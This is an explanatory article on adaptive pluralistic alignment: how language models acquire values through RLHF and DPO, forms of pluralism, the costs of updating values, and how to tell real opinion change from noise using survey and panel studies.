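# Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment: Keeping AI Systems Current as Society's Values Change

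## How a language model gets its values, and what pluralism adds

Adaptive pluralistic alignment is the problem of keeping an AI system in step with the values of a varied population as those values change, without repeating the expensive parts of its training. The term comes from *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026). "Alignment" means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values. It is pluralistic when the target is the differing values of many people instead of one pooled standard. The systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models acquire their values in stages, mostly before the public uses them.

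### Pretraining and finetuning

In pretraining, developers feed a neural network an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next. The network absorbs facts and opinions along the way. But the resulting model only continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answered the same prompt with just two sentences about Bush and his terms in office.

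That further training is called finetuning, and it adjusts the same weights using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. In supervised finetuning, the data consists of prompts paired with good answers. Later work builds on the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and the finetuning set held about 13,000 prompts. This step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. A small dataset can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal with little computing, and the people who write the answers decide what a good answer looks like.

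### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. People first compare outputs from the language model. Developers then train a reward model on these comparisons, a second network that scores any output by how much people would prefer it. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

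The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If output *i* has score $r_i$ and output *j* has score $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers *i* to *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Suppose one answer scores 2 and another scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference counts, so scores of 7 and 6 would also give 0.73. To fit the reward model, developers work backwards from the choices people made to find the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward as a modelling device, distinct from human values.

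In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score when the language model moves far from its starting point. They do this because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model tends to find odd outputs that score highly but that people don't like.

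Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same objective by training the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and needs the same human choices.

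RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a recent Amazon recipe with eight stages. Several stages reward the model for results a computer can check without relying on anyone's values, such as a correct sum or a program that runs. RLHF comes last and shapes open-ended answers, which have no such check and include most of the contested material.

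### Whose preferences, and from when

A reward model summarises choices that particular people made in a particular period. Ouyang and colleagues report that theirs was trained on the choices of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time, and to save money, each comparison usually went to only one contractor. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, and the prompts came largely from OpenAI's early customers. The researchers wrote that the resulting model reflects the stated preferences of that group and not any broader notion of "human values".

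It also reflects them only as they were when the comparisons were collected. Companies buy comparisons under contracts. According to Lambert, a typical contract might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. After the last delivery, the fitted scores stay the same even if the contractors or anyone else change their minds.

A model's values can fall behind society's before the model is released. Chang and colleagues bought no new human judgments for their 2026 model. They trained it on public data, much of it unchanged since others released it, so any human preferences recorded in that data are older than the model. Developers also use language models for many of the comparisons that people once made. This is cheaper, but the judging model was itself trained earlier, so its judgments may be out of date too.

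### What pooling discards

Most developers pool all annotators' comparisons and fit a single reward model to them. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to a contested question, and 60 prefer answer A while 40 prefer answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best fit scores A higher than B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

A language model that simply maximises its score will now give answer A every time, because any positive gap is enough. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the point with a split of 51 to 49. The penalty for straying softens this, by an amount one can work out. Rafailov and colleagues give the formula for the model that best balances score against penalty:

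$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model assigned to answer *y*, $r(y)$ is the answer's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gave A and B equally often. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time, preserving the 60–40 split. With β at 0.5 it gives A 69 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.1, 98 per cent. The share left for the minority view therefore depends on β, which developers mainly use to keep training stable.

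The result also depends on the starting model. If that model already gave A 80 per cent of the time, training with β at 1 raises the figure to about 86 per cent. Xiao and colleagues prove that this kind of distortion persists even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. They propose a different penalty to make the model's answers match the reward model's scores, which cut the mismatch by 29 and 41 per cent in tests on two small models.

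That repair restores proportions, but it cannot restore who held which view, because the pooled reward model never had that information. A gap of 0.41 could come from a population where sixty people firmly want A and forty firmly want B, or from one where everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A six times in ten. If eleven of the sixty later switch to B, the majority now favors B, but the reward model contains no individual records for the developer to update. Pooling is in effect a voting system, though few developers would say they chose one. Freedman notes that it amounts to a Borda count, which awards points by rank.

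How much a single pooled score loses depends on the question. It loses little where people largely agree, for example that an answer should be clear and follow the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the held-out contractors with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per cent for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The drop is small, but the contractors had all passed the same screening test, and a more varied population might well have produced a bigger one.

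There is some direct evidence of narrowing on questions of opinion. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared people's answers to international opinion surveys with those of models before and after alignment training. For Llama 2 13B and respondents in the United States, the distance between the two sets of answers, which is zero when they match, rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after it. Most of the other comparisons went the same way. These are old models, and *Position* calls for larger experiments.

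### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues set out three alternatives to a pooled score, which differ in how a model should handle disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates these alternatives with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In the example, residents hold three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep current access for cars.

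Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is some inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked about the streets, such a model would set out all three positions and the reasons for each. The model goes out of date when the window moves. For example, residents may have begun to support closing streets only at weekends, but the model leaves this option out. It may also still present a position as reasonable when hardly anyone now defends it.

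A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully take on a perspective that someone specifies. If told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it might recommend more car-free streets only where permit holders can still drive to the door. But the model's picture of that perspective can become outdated. If people with limited mobility now want wider pavements more than driving permits, a user who asks for their view gets the one they used to hold. Because the model still responds to the instruction, the error is hard to notice without asking the people concerned.

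Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50 per cent of residents want broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model's answers over many runs should divide in the same way. This is useful for testing a survey before paying for real respondents, for example. The model is out of date as soon as the shares change, say to 35, 45 and 20 per cent. An Overton-pluralistic answer would not need to change in that case, because all three positions still have plenty of support. Whether a system is out of date therefore depends partly on which form of pluralism its designers intended.

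Each form has its own weakness. An Overton answer can make a fringe view seem more legitimate than it is. Steering towards a group can produce a stereotype of that group. Matching how often people hold each opinion reproduces harmful opinions too, and it makes no sense for matters of fact. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time.

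All three also need someone to say whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani show that an average can hide large differences between groups. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group favour a proposal, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall figure of 50 per cent. The average would also stay the same if the two groups switched positions over time.

An outdated model may misreport what people think, and it may also contribute to value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and persists because something, such as an AI system, keeps reinforcing it. Freedman asks the reader to imagine that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop, which gave the field of AI its name, had built an AI system and aligned it to their own values, and that people had used it ever since as widely as they use language models today. Its values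 would now look repressive, and people's constant use of it would have made those values harder to leave behind. Experiments are needed to determine whether present-day models entrench beliefs in this way.

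## The problem: staying current without starting over

Freedman defines adaptive pluralistic alignment as the problem of updating a pluralistically aligned system to follow society's changing values "without repeating costly pretraining, finetuning, or large-scale reward modeling". Her imagined AI system of 1956 helps to show what each clause of that definition excludes.

### The definition, clause by clause

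The system has to be pluralistic to begin with. The 1956 system is not, because it has the values of one small group of researchers. If its owners had replaced those values in 1976 with those of a new group, the system would have been more modern, but it would still have applied one standard to everybody. To fall under the definition, it would have needed some record of the disagreements of 1956. For example, many American states still banned interracial marriage that year, while some Americans thought the bans unjust.

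Updating an AI system means following a population's values, which can change without anyone changing their mind. Older people die, younger people grow up and others move in. Freedman's mathematical model of value change covers both this turnover and changes of mind. The difference affects whom a developer should ask. A developer who went back in 1976 to the people who supplied the 1956 judgments would miss everyone who was a child in 1956. Freedman's method recruits new participants for each update.

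The update comes after the values have changed. In 1966 the system should reflect the opinions of 1966, and it doesn't have to predict those of 1986. This differs from progress alignment, which tries to learn how moral views develop. The system therefore always lags by at least the time it takes to collect new judgments and use them. Freedman accepts the lag because following changes in values is simpler than forecasting them. This approach also lets her test her method on simulated people from the past, since the procedure works the same way whether the new data comes from an earlier or a later time.

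The clause about cost is the least precise. "Large-scale" allows some new reward modelling, and Freedman sets no threshold, so a method that only halves the cost might or might not qualify. The clause does rule out the obvious remedy of repeating the whole process in 1966, 1976 and every decade after that. Repetition would keep the system current if somebody paid for it, but Freedman worries that developers facing that cost will postpone the job or skip it, and people will go on using a system with old values.

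### Three neighbouring problems

Most work on pluralism deals with values at a single moment. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how well language models handle social norms, observes that pluralistic methods treat values as diverse across people but static in time. For example, a housing co-operative might survey its members in 2026, find that 60 per cent would allow dogs and 40 per cent would not, and set up an AI assistant that presents the two positions in those proportions. This is one-time pluralism, and it may be all the co-operative needs for a while. By 2029, however, new members and changed minds might have shifted the split to 45 per cent in favour and 55 per cent against. If the co-operative then surveys a sample of its members and adjusts the assistant without changing the expensive underlying model, it has solved a small case of adaptive pluralistic alignment.

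Personalisation also involves updating, but for one person at a time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which every user has an assistant with its own running model of that user's values. At each step, the assistant's model moves part of the way towards what the user values now:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

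$V_t$ stands for the user's values at step *t*, $M_t$ for the assistant's model of them, and λ, between 0 and 1, for the speed of learning. If a user gives up meat, an assistant with λ at 0.5 closes half the gap between its model and the user's new values in one step. With λ at 0.1, it needs seven steps to get that far and suggests too much meat in the meantime. So a personal assistant can become outdated too, as Tomašev and colleagues point out.

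However, personalisation cannot settle a shared decision. Even if every member of the co-operative had a perfectly up-to-date assistant, the co-operative would still need one rule about dogs. Freedman refers to such decisions when she mentions AI systems that moderate online communities or help to run organ exchanges.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) treat time differently in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*. One decision often cannot satisfy everybody, but a series of decisions can satisfy different people in turn, which they call temporal pluralism. In their example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has so far had their preferred kind of restaurant. The score for the whole series is the product of all these counts.

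The product is higher when the dinners are spread evenly. If each friend has had two of the first ten dinners, the product is 2⁵, or 32. If one friend has had six and the others one each, it is 6. If one friend has had none, it is zero, which makes the score for the whole series zero even if the assistant makes up for it later. This matters even if the friends' tastes never change. If one of them switches from steak to sushi, the assistant will keep booking steakhouses on her turn until somebody corrects its record of what she likes. Klassen and colleagues list such changes of preference as a separate issue.

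### What a full realignment costs

Aligning a model from scratch means paying for pretraining, finetuning, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model. There are few reliable public cost figures for recent models.

Pretraining is the largest expense in building a model from scratch. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, call repeating it on updated data prohibitively expensive. But a change in values seldom requires new pretraining, because a model's grammar and factual knowledge do not become outdated when opinion shifts on a moral question.

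There are exceptions. The 1956 system would have read nothing about social media, so it could not have written a sensible answer about it, even if the people judging its answers were up to date. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) suggests another exception. It sorts a model's values by how deep an intervention it takes to shift them, and it places power and tradition among the deeply rooted values of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. It concludes that some values do not respond to partial finetuning at all and need full pretraining. Both model families date from 2024 and the result may not carry over to current ones, but it is a reason not to assume that a little finetuning can undo anything a model learned in pretraining.

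Whether a system needs finetuning again when society's values change depends on where it stores those values. RLHF stores them in the language model's weights, so updating them means adjusting the weights again. Some methods have the language model write several answers and use a separate component to choose one, so the values can be updated without changing the language model.

When values change, a developer always has to collect new human judgments, because the old comparisons record the old values. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) notes that supervised finetuning, RLHF and DPO all depend heavily on large-scale human annotation. Lambert puts the price of a small annotation contract at around $500,000. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a "multi-million-dollar" effort but gives no source for the figure.

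Better tools can produce more annotations from the same budget. *onPanda* (2026) compares how many preference pairs three annotation methods yield per prompt. Annotators produced 7.43 pairs by correcting an answer at the exact point where it went wrong, 6 by ranking four answers, and 0.95 by editing a finished answer. That is a large gain for teaching a model a single standard, but it helps less in measuring a population's opinions, since seven pairs from one person still reflect only that person's opinion.

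Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the judgments don't have to be new. In their method, TRACE, a language model rereads the old comparisons under a new written policy. If the policy now allows only the answer that people once rejected, TRACE reverses the preference. If it allows neither answer, TRACE trains the model being updated away from both. If it still allows the old favourite, TRACE keeps the pair to help keep the model's behaviour stable. The method costs less than new annotation, and it avoids the risk, raised in *The Realignment Problem*, that annotators will drift in how they interpret revised guidelines.

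The saving reduced quality somewhat. Human judges preferred the answers of models fully retrained with DPO to those of TRACE in 68.2 per cent of comparisons on one dataset and 74.6 per cent on another. Somebody also has to decide what the new policy says. Because the policy sorts every answer into compliant or non-compliant, it cannot represent a population that divides 55 to 45, so developers of a pluralistic system would still have to ask people for their views.

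A developer has to update the reward model with the new judgments but doesn't have to rebuild all of it. Some methods refit only a few parameters for each person and leave the rest unchanged.

A developer who only wants newer values would keep the pretrained model and pay for a new round of preference collection, reward modelling and finetuning. The saving from adaptation should be measured against the cost of that round. Freedman cites the fast-growing cost of training frontier models as one reason why full realignment will not always be affordable, but that figure makes the saving look larger than it is.

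### When adaptation pays for itself

Let *R* be the cost of one conventional round of this kind. An adaptive method has a one-time extra cost *F* for building its reusable parts, and a cost *u* for each update. It may also have an extra cost *q* for each query, if it does additional work every time someone uses the system. With *m* queries between one update and the next, the adaptive method is cheaper after *n* updates if

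$$F + n(u + mq) < nR, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad n > \frac{F}{R - u - mq}$$

The second form holds only when *R* is greater than *u* + *mq*. Otherwise each adaptive update costs at least as much as a conventional round, and the developer never recovers the money spent on *F*.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the price per million tokens. A conventional round costs $2 million, and building the reusable parts costs an extra $3 million. For each update, 1,000 people make 20 comparisons each at $5 per comparison, so *u* is $100,000. The method generates ten candidate answers to every query and picks one. Each answer is 300 tokens long (a token is a word or word fragment). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Neon at $15 per million output tokens. At that price, the nine extra answers cost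 about 4 cents per query.

| Updates so far | Conventional rounds | Adaptive method, 10 million queries per update | Adaptive method, 50 million queries per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0m | $3.5m | $5.1m |
| 2 | $4.0m | $4.0m | $7.2m |
| 3 | $6.0m | $4.5m | $9.3m |
| 4 | $8.0m | $5.0m | $11.4m |

With 10 million queries per update, the two approaches have cost the same in total after the second update, and the adaptive method is cheaper from the third. With 50 million, the adaptive method costs more, and the gap grows with each update. It can become cheaper only if there are fewer than 47.5 million queries per update. A chatbot with ten million users who each ask one question a day would pass that limit in five days.

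So a method that is very cheap to update can still be the more expensive choice for a busy service. The service can reduce the expense by using the extra step only for contested questions. If those make up one query in twenty, the limit rises to 950 million queries. Falling token prices also help, and Artificial Analysis puts Neon's price 25 per cent below the standard price of another recent Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that runs its own model also pays less than the list price.

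The financial case for adaptation also depends on how fast values change, and it is weakest where they change slowly. A service that handles 100 million queries a year and updates once a year is well over the limit of 47.5 million queries between updates. If it has to update ten times a year, only 10 million queries fall between updates, and the adaptive method is much cheaper.

### What cheap adaptation requires

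A developer benefits from paying *F* only if what it paid for can be reused and suits the new values as well as the old. In Freedman's method, new participants answer a selection of the original questions, which works well when people's answers to those questions have changed. Questions written in 1956 could detect a change of opinion about marriage, but like the system's pretraining text, they wouldn't cover social media. Once the set no longer contains the questions that divide people, the developer has to pay at least part of *F* again.

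Updates also have to work with few new judgments. The total is the number of people multiplied by the number of comparisons each one makes, so it can be reduced by asking each person fewer questions or by asking fewer people. The first is safer, because it only makes the estimate of each person's views less precise, while asking fewer people can leave out whole groups. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population has about twenty members in a random sample of 1,000, but about two in a sample of 100.

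An update should change only what it is meant to change. If the co-operative's members have changed their minds about dogs, the assistant's answers about noise should stay the same. Further training makes this hard to guarantee because of catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in a model's earlier abilities when it learns something new. Chen and colleagues compare the remedies by the resources they need. Mixing old examples into the new training takes a lot of storage but adds no delay when the model answers. Adding separate modules takes few resources in training but slows each answer slightly, which means a lower *u* and a higher *q* in the formula. Precise changes do seem possible. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports experiments that changed one value at a time, and a model's other values stayed close to where they had been.

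Finally, a developer needs to be able to check and reverse an update, since a new sample of people may turn out to be unrepresentative. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes a way to monitor AI systems against institutional policies, warns that a scoring scheme calibrated to the first year's policy may be systematically wrong by the third, even if the model has not changed. It recommends, in part, version-stamping, which keeps the scores tied to current standards and preserves the earlier record. Version-stamping would also suit updates to a system's values. If each update comes with its date, its questions and a description of who answered them, a developer can compare the system's answers before and after. An update stored as a small separate file is easy to reverse, but reversing one that is spread through a language model's weights requires a complete copy of the old model.

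### Does cost explain outdated values?

Freedman's case rests on the premise that developers let values go stale because realignment costs too much. She argues for this without measuring it, and the behaviour of the largest laboratories seems to count against it. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, by Artificial Analysis's count. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October that the model was available to everyone, and five weeks later Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon was replacing it in the Gemini app. A company that is already training a new model has budgeted for most of the work, so updating its values would add little beyond the cost of the new judgments. A few million dollars is not a good reason for a company of that size to let values go stale.

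But a new model can be trained on old judgments. If a laboratory collects comparisons once a year and releases a model every two weeks, the values in its latest model can still be a year old. Artificial Analysis reports that Neon improved in knowledge work, visual reasoning, coding, price and speed, all of which a company can improve without asking people anything new about their values. Amazon, for instance, bought no new judgments for its 2026 model.

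Other ingredients carry over from one model to the next. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives January 2025 as Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff, the same month as for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026) based a new robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on the existing Gemini 3.5 Flash. A company could also reuse data on human preferences, which Google (2026) lists among the data it used to train Gemini after pretraining. Neither the knowledge cutoff nor the release date shows how old Google's preference data is, because the cutoff applies to facts and people may have compared answers long after it.

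Model releases also don't follow changes in society's values. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google had still not released its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro in early September, though its chief executive had promised it for June.

Many AI users are also outside this cycle. Anyone can download Google's Gemma 4 and run it on their own machines. NVIDIA gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemma 4's pretraining data, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published test results for the model on 6 April, about 15 months later. A town council that has downloaded Gemma 4 keeps the same weights until it decides to replace them, whatever Google releases in the meantime. Replacing them may mean repeating the council's own adjustments and tests. Freedman is referring to organisations like this when she writes of those that cannot afford to keep retraining frontier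 models, and her premise is plausible for them. How much this matters overall depends on how long downloaded models stay in use, which is harder to track than a release date.

At the large laboratories, the better explanation for outdated values may be that nobody has commissioned new judgments, or that the people who supply the judgments are a poor sample of the public. Cheaper updates would not fix either problem by themselves. They could still be useful, because a laboratory that replaces its models every few weeks needs a way to carry values from one to the next. The personal reward models in Freedman's pipeline score finished text, so in principle they can score a new model's answers from the day it is released. The laboratory would have to check the reward models first, since the new model's writing may differ from the text they were trained on.

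## Telling a change of values from noise

A developer who asks people the same questions a few years later will almost always get somewhat different answers, and has to decide whether to update the system. In the housing co-operative example, support for allowing dogs fell from 60 to 45 per cent in three years. If members changed their minds or newcomers with other views replaced them, the co-operative's values have changed and the developer should update its assistant. But the second survey may have reached a different mix of members, for example more of those who live next to the garden. Or many members may have no firm view about dogs and give whichever answer occurs to them that day. In those cases the co-operative's values have not changed, and an update would make the assistant less accurate.

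Ordinary preference data can't separate a change of values from noise because it records which answer someone preferred but not why. If each comparison goes to one person once, the data also doesn't show whether that person would choose the same way again. Opinion researchers have worked on the same problem for decades, with better data.

### One opinion over thirty years

The polling company Gallup first asked Americans in 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and 27 per cent said yes. According to Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), support peaked at 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 and fell to 65 per cent by May 2026. The latest poll covered 1,001 adults and has a margin of error of 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 44-point rise from 1996 to the peak.

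Over shorter periods the series is much harder to interpret. Support was 53 per cent in May 2011, 48 per cent that December and 50 per cent the following May. In 2004, Gallup found 42 per cent in favour in May, after asking other questions about gay and lesbian rights, and 32 per cent in July, without asking those questions first. Gallup lists the two kinds of poll separately for this reason. A developer who changed the order of the questions between two rounds of annotation could easily mistake the effect of the new order for a change of values.

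A real change can also be easy to miss when it happens in small steps. From 2022 to 2026 the yearly figures were 71, 71, 69, 68 and 65, and no year-to-year change exceeds the margin of error. Two polls that each have a margin of 4 points must differ by about 5.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the total fall of 6 points is barely large enough. *Sexual morality* finds supporting evidence in a second series, the General Social Survey, which has questioned new samples of Americans every year or two since 1972. In that survey, opposition to same-sex relations has risen slightly since 2020.

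The fall is also uneven across parties. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support among Republicans fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent, while support among Democrats stayed at 87 per cent. A year earlier, Gallup (2025) had found the widest gap between the parties since the series began. An AI system that followed only the national average would register a change only a third as large as the one among Republicans.

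Attitudes toward same-sex marriage have changed unusually far and fast. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, measured the rate of change in 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey had asked about repeatedly and 187 from a series of election surveys, and found none that had changed more or faster. Attitudes toward abortion are more typical. In 1972, 48.9 per cent of Americans thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to a legal abortion, and in 2016 the figure was 43.9 per cent. On most questions, a developer should expect little real change within a few years and be suspicious of a sudden jump.

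### Changed minds or new generations

When a population's opinion does move, researchers can estimate how much of the movement comes from each cause. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used the share of Americans who said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all". It rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. They fitted a straight-line model that predicts a person's answer from the year of the survey and the person's year of birth, and then split the change in two:

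$$\text{change} \approx b_{\text{survey}} \times (\text{years elapsed}) + b_{\text{birth}} \times (\text{rise in average birth year})$$

The first term measures change within generations, meaning how far people born in the same year moved over time. The second measures generational replacement, because the average birth year rises as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. The results, in percentage points, differ sharply by period.

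| Period | Change within generations | Generational replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Until 1991, opinion looked static because the two processes cancelled out. Younger generations were more accepting, but each generation became less accepting over time. After 1991, both processes moved opinion in the same direction, and most of the change happened within generations. A known weakness of the method is that it can't fully separate the effects of birth year from those of age.

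It also relies on surveys that questioned different people each time, so it shows that generations changed their views but not how any individual did. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, used data from 2008 to 2016 from a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. They also consider the shift too rapid to be explained by generational replacement alone.

On most other subjects, lasting changes of mind seem to be rare among adults. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how somebody answers the same question at successive times:

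$$\text{active updating: } y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t \qquad\qquad \text{settled dispositions: } y_t = U + v_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the person's answer at time *t*, and $v_t$ is whatever influenced them at that time, such as a news story. Under active updating, the influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so it lasts. Under settled dispositions, the person has a fixed tendency *U* and drifts back to it. It takes three interviews to distinguish these two cases. If changes last, the third answer should resemble the second more than the first, but if they fade, it should be about equally close to both.

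Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested whether settled dispositions or active updating better fitted people's answers to 183 questions in three panels of the General Social Survey, 536 cases in all. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and active updating in 16 per cent, with the rest unclear. The method leaned towards active updating, since lasting change in a small part of the sample could be enough to favour it. In their earlier study, gay rights were among the exceptions to the settled pattern. They advise researchers to assume that a change in someone's answer won't be permanent.

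These panels lasted only about four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course (2023)*, which uses six long-running panels, points to growing evidence that people do change after major transitions in their lives. If one person in fifty changed each year, the effect would be hard to see in a short panel but could matter a lot over twenty years.

Freedman's method recruits new participants for each update, so it detects shifts in values caused both by people changing their minds and by new generations, but it can't measure how much each contributed.

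### When the sample changes

A new sample may differ from the old one in ways that have nothing to do with time, such as the ages of the people in it. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 78 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, against 70 per cent of those aged 35 to 54 and 52 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Suppose a developer's first group of annotators has equal numbers from each age band and matches these rates. About 67 per cent of the group would support same-sex marriage. If the next group is 60 per cent young, 30 per cent middle-aged and 10 per cent older, the figure would be 73 per cent. Support would appear to rise by about six points, as much as it has fallen nationally since 2022, even though nobody had changed their mind.

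Gallup deals with this by weighting its answers to match the national population on age, education, party and several other characteristics. AI developers could do the same if they recorded those characteristics. But weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as how much time a person spends using chatbots, and people who sign up for annotation work may well differ from the rest of the population in such traits.

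### The kidney-allocation study

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with a moral question and how much it harms an AI model trained on the answers. For each pair of hypothetical patients, participants decided which one should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list, past violent crimes and alcohol consumption before diagnosis.

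The researchers invited people to five sessions, each up to three days apart, so the whole study took at most about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the features in a different order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Two of the six were easy because seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The other four had more even trade-offs, and in the hardest two, four features favoured each patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and finished at least three sessions. The results cover only those 404, who were probably more careful than average.

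*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated scenario that match their most frequent answer. Someone who sees a scenario ten times and picks patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5, an even split. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario. They were less stable on scenarios they found harder and when they considered more features. Those who took longer to answer were also slightly less stable, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistency.

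*Model stability* describes whether someone seems to be using the same rule from one session to the next. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and counted how often the predictions agreed, with a correction for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

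If two models agree on 85 per cent of comparisons and chance alone would give 50 per cent, the score is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. Identical models score 1.

A low score doesn't prove that a person's rule has changed. A model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers will vary from session to session even if the person's views don't change, and people with low response stability tended to have low model stability too. Comparing sessions over different lengths of time provides better evidence, because pure noise should produce as much disagreement between sessions two days apart as between sessions ten days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap grew, which suggests some real change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

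The study then divided participants at the median of each measure. The 147 people who were stable on both tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, and so did the 49 who had stable responses but unstable models. The 55 with unstable responses but stable models kept using many features throughout. The 153 who were unstable on both kept changing how much each feature counted. The study measured this shifting as a running total, which can only go up, so its steady growth over the sessions is less informative than it looks.

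Instability made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model finetuned on everyone's answers together, but it made more errors for every group. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable participants also rose with the number of questions since training. If their answers had just been random, the errors should have been high from the start and stayed level.

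The participants had no medical training and were making hypothetical decisions, and their wavering over two weeks is very different from Americans' change of mind about marriage over decades. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. The study is most useful for estimating how much disagreement to expect when society has had no time to change.

### Which preference should count

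Suppose a participant at first considers both the years of life a transplant would add and the patient's dependent children, but by the fifth session considers only the years of life. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should then follow her earlier preference, her later one, an average of the two, or none of these.

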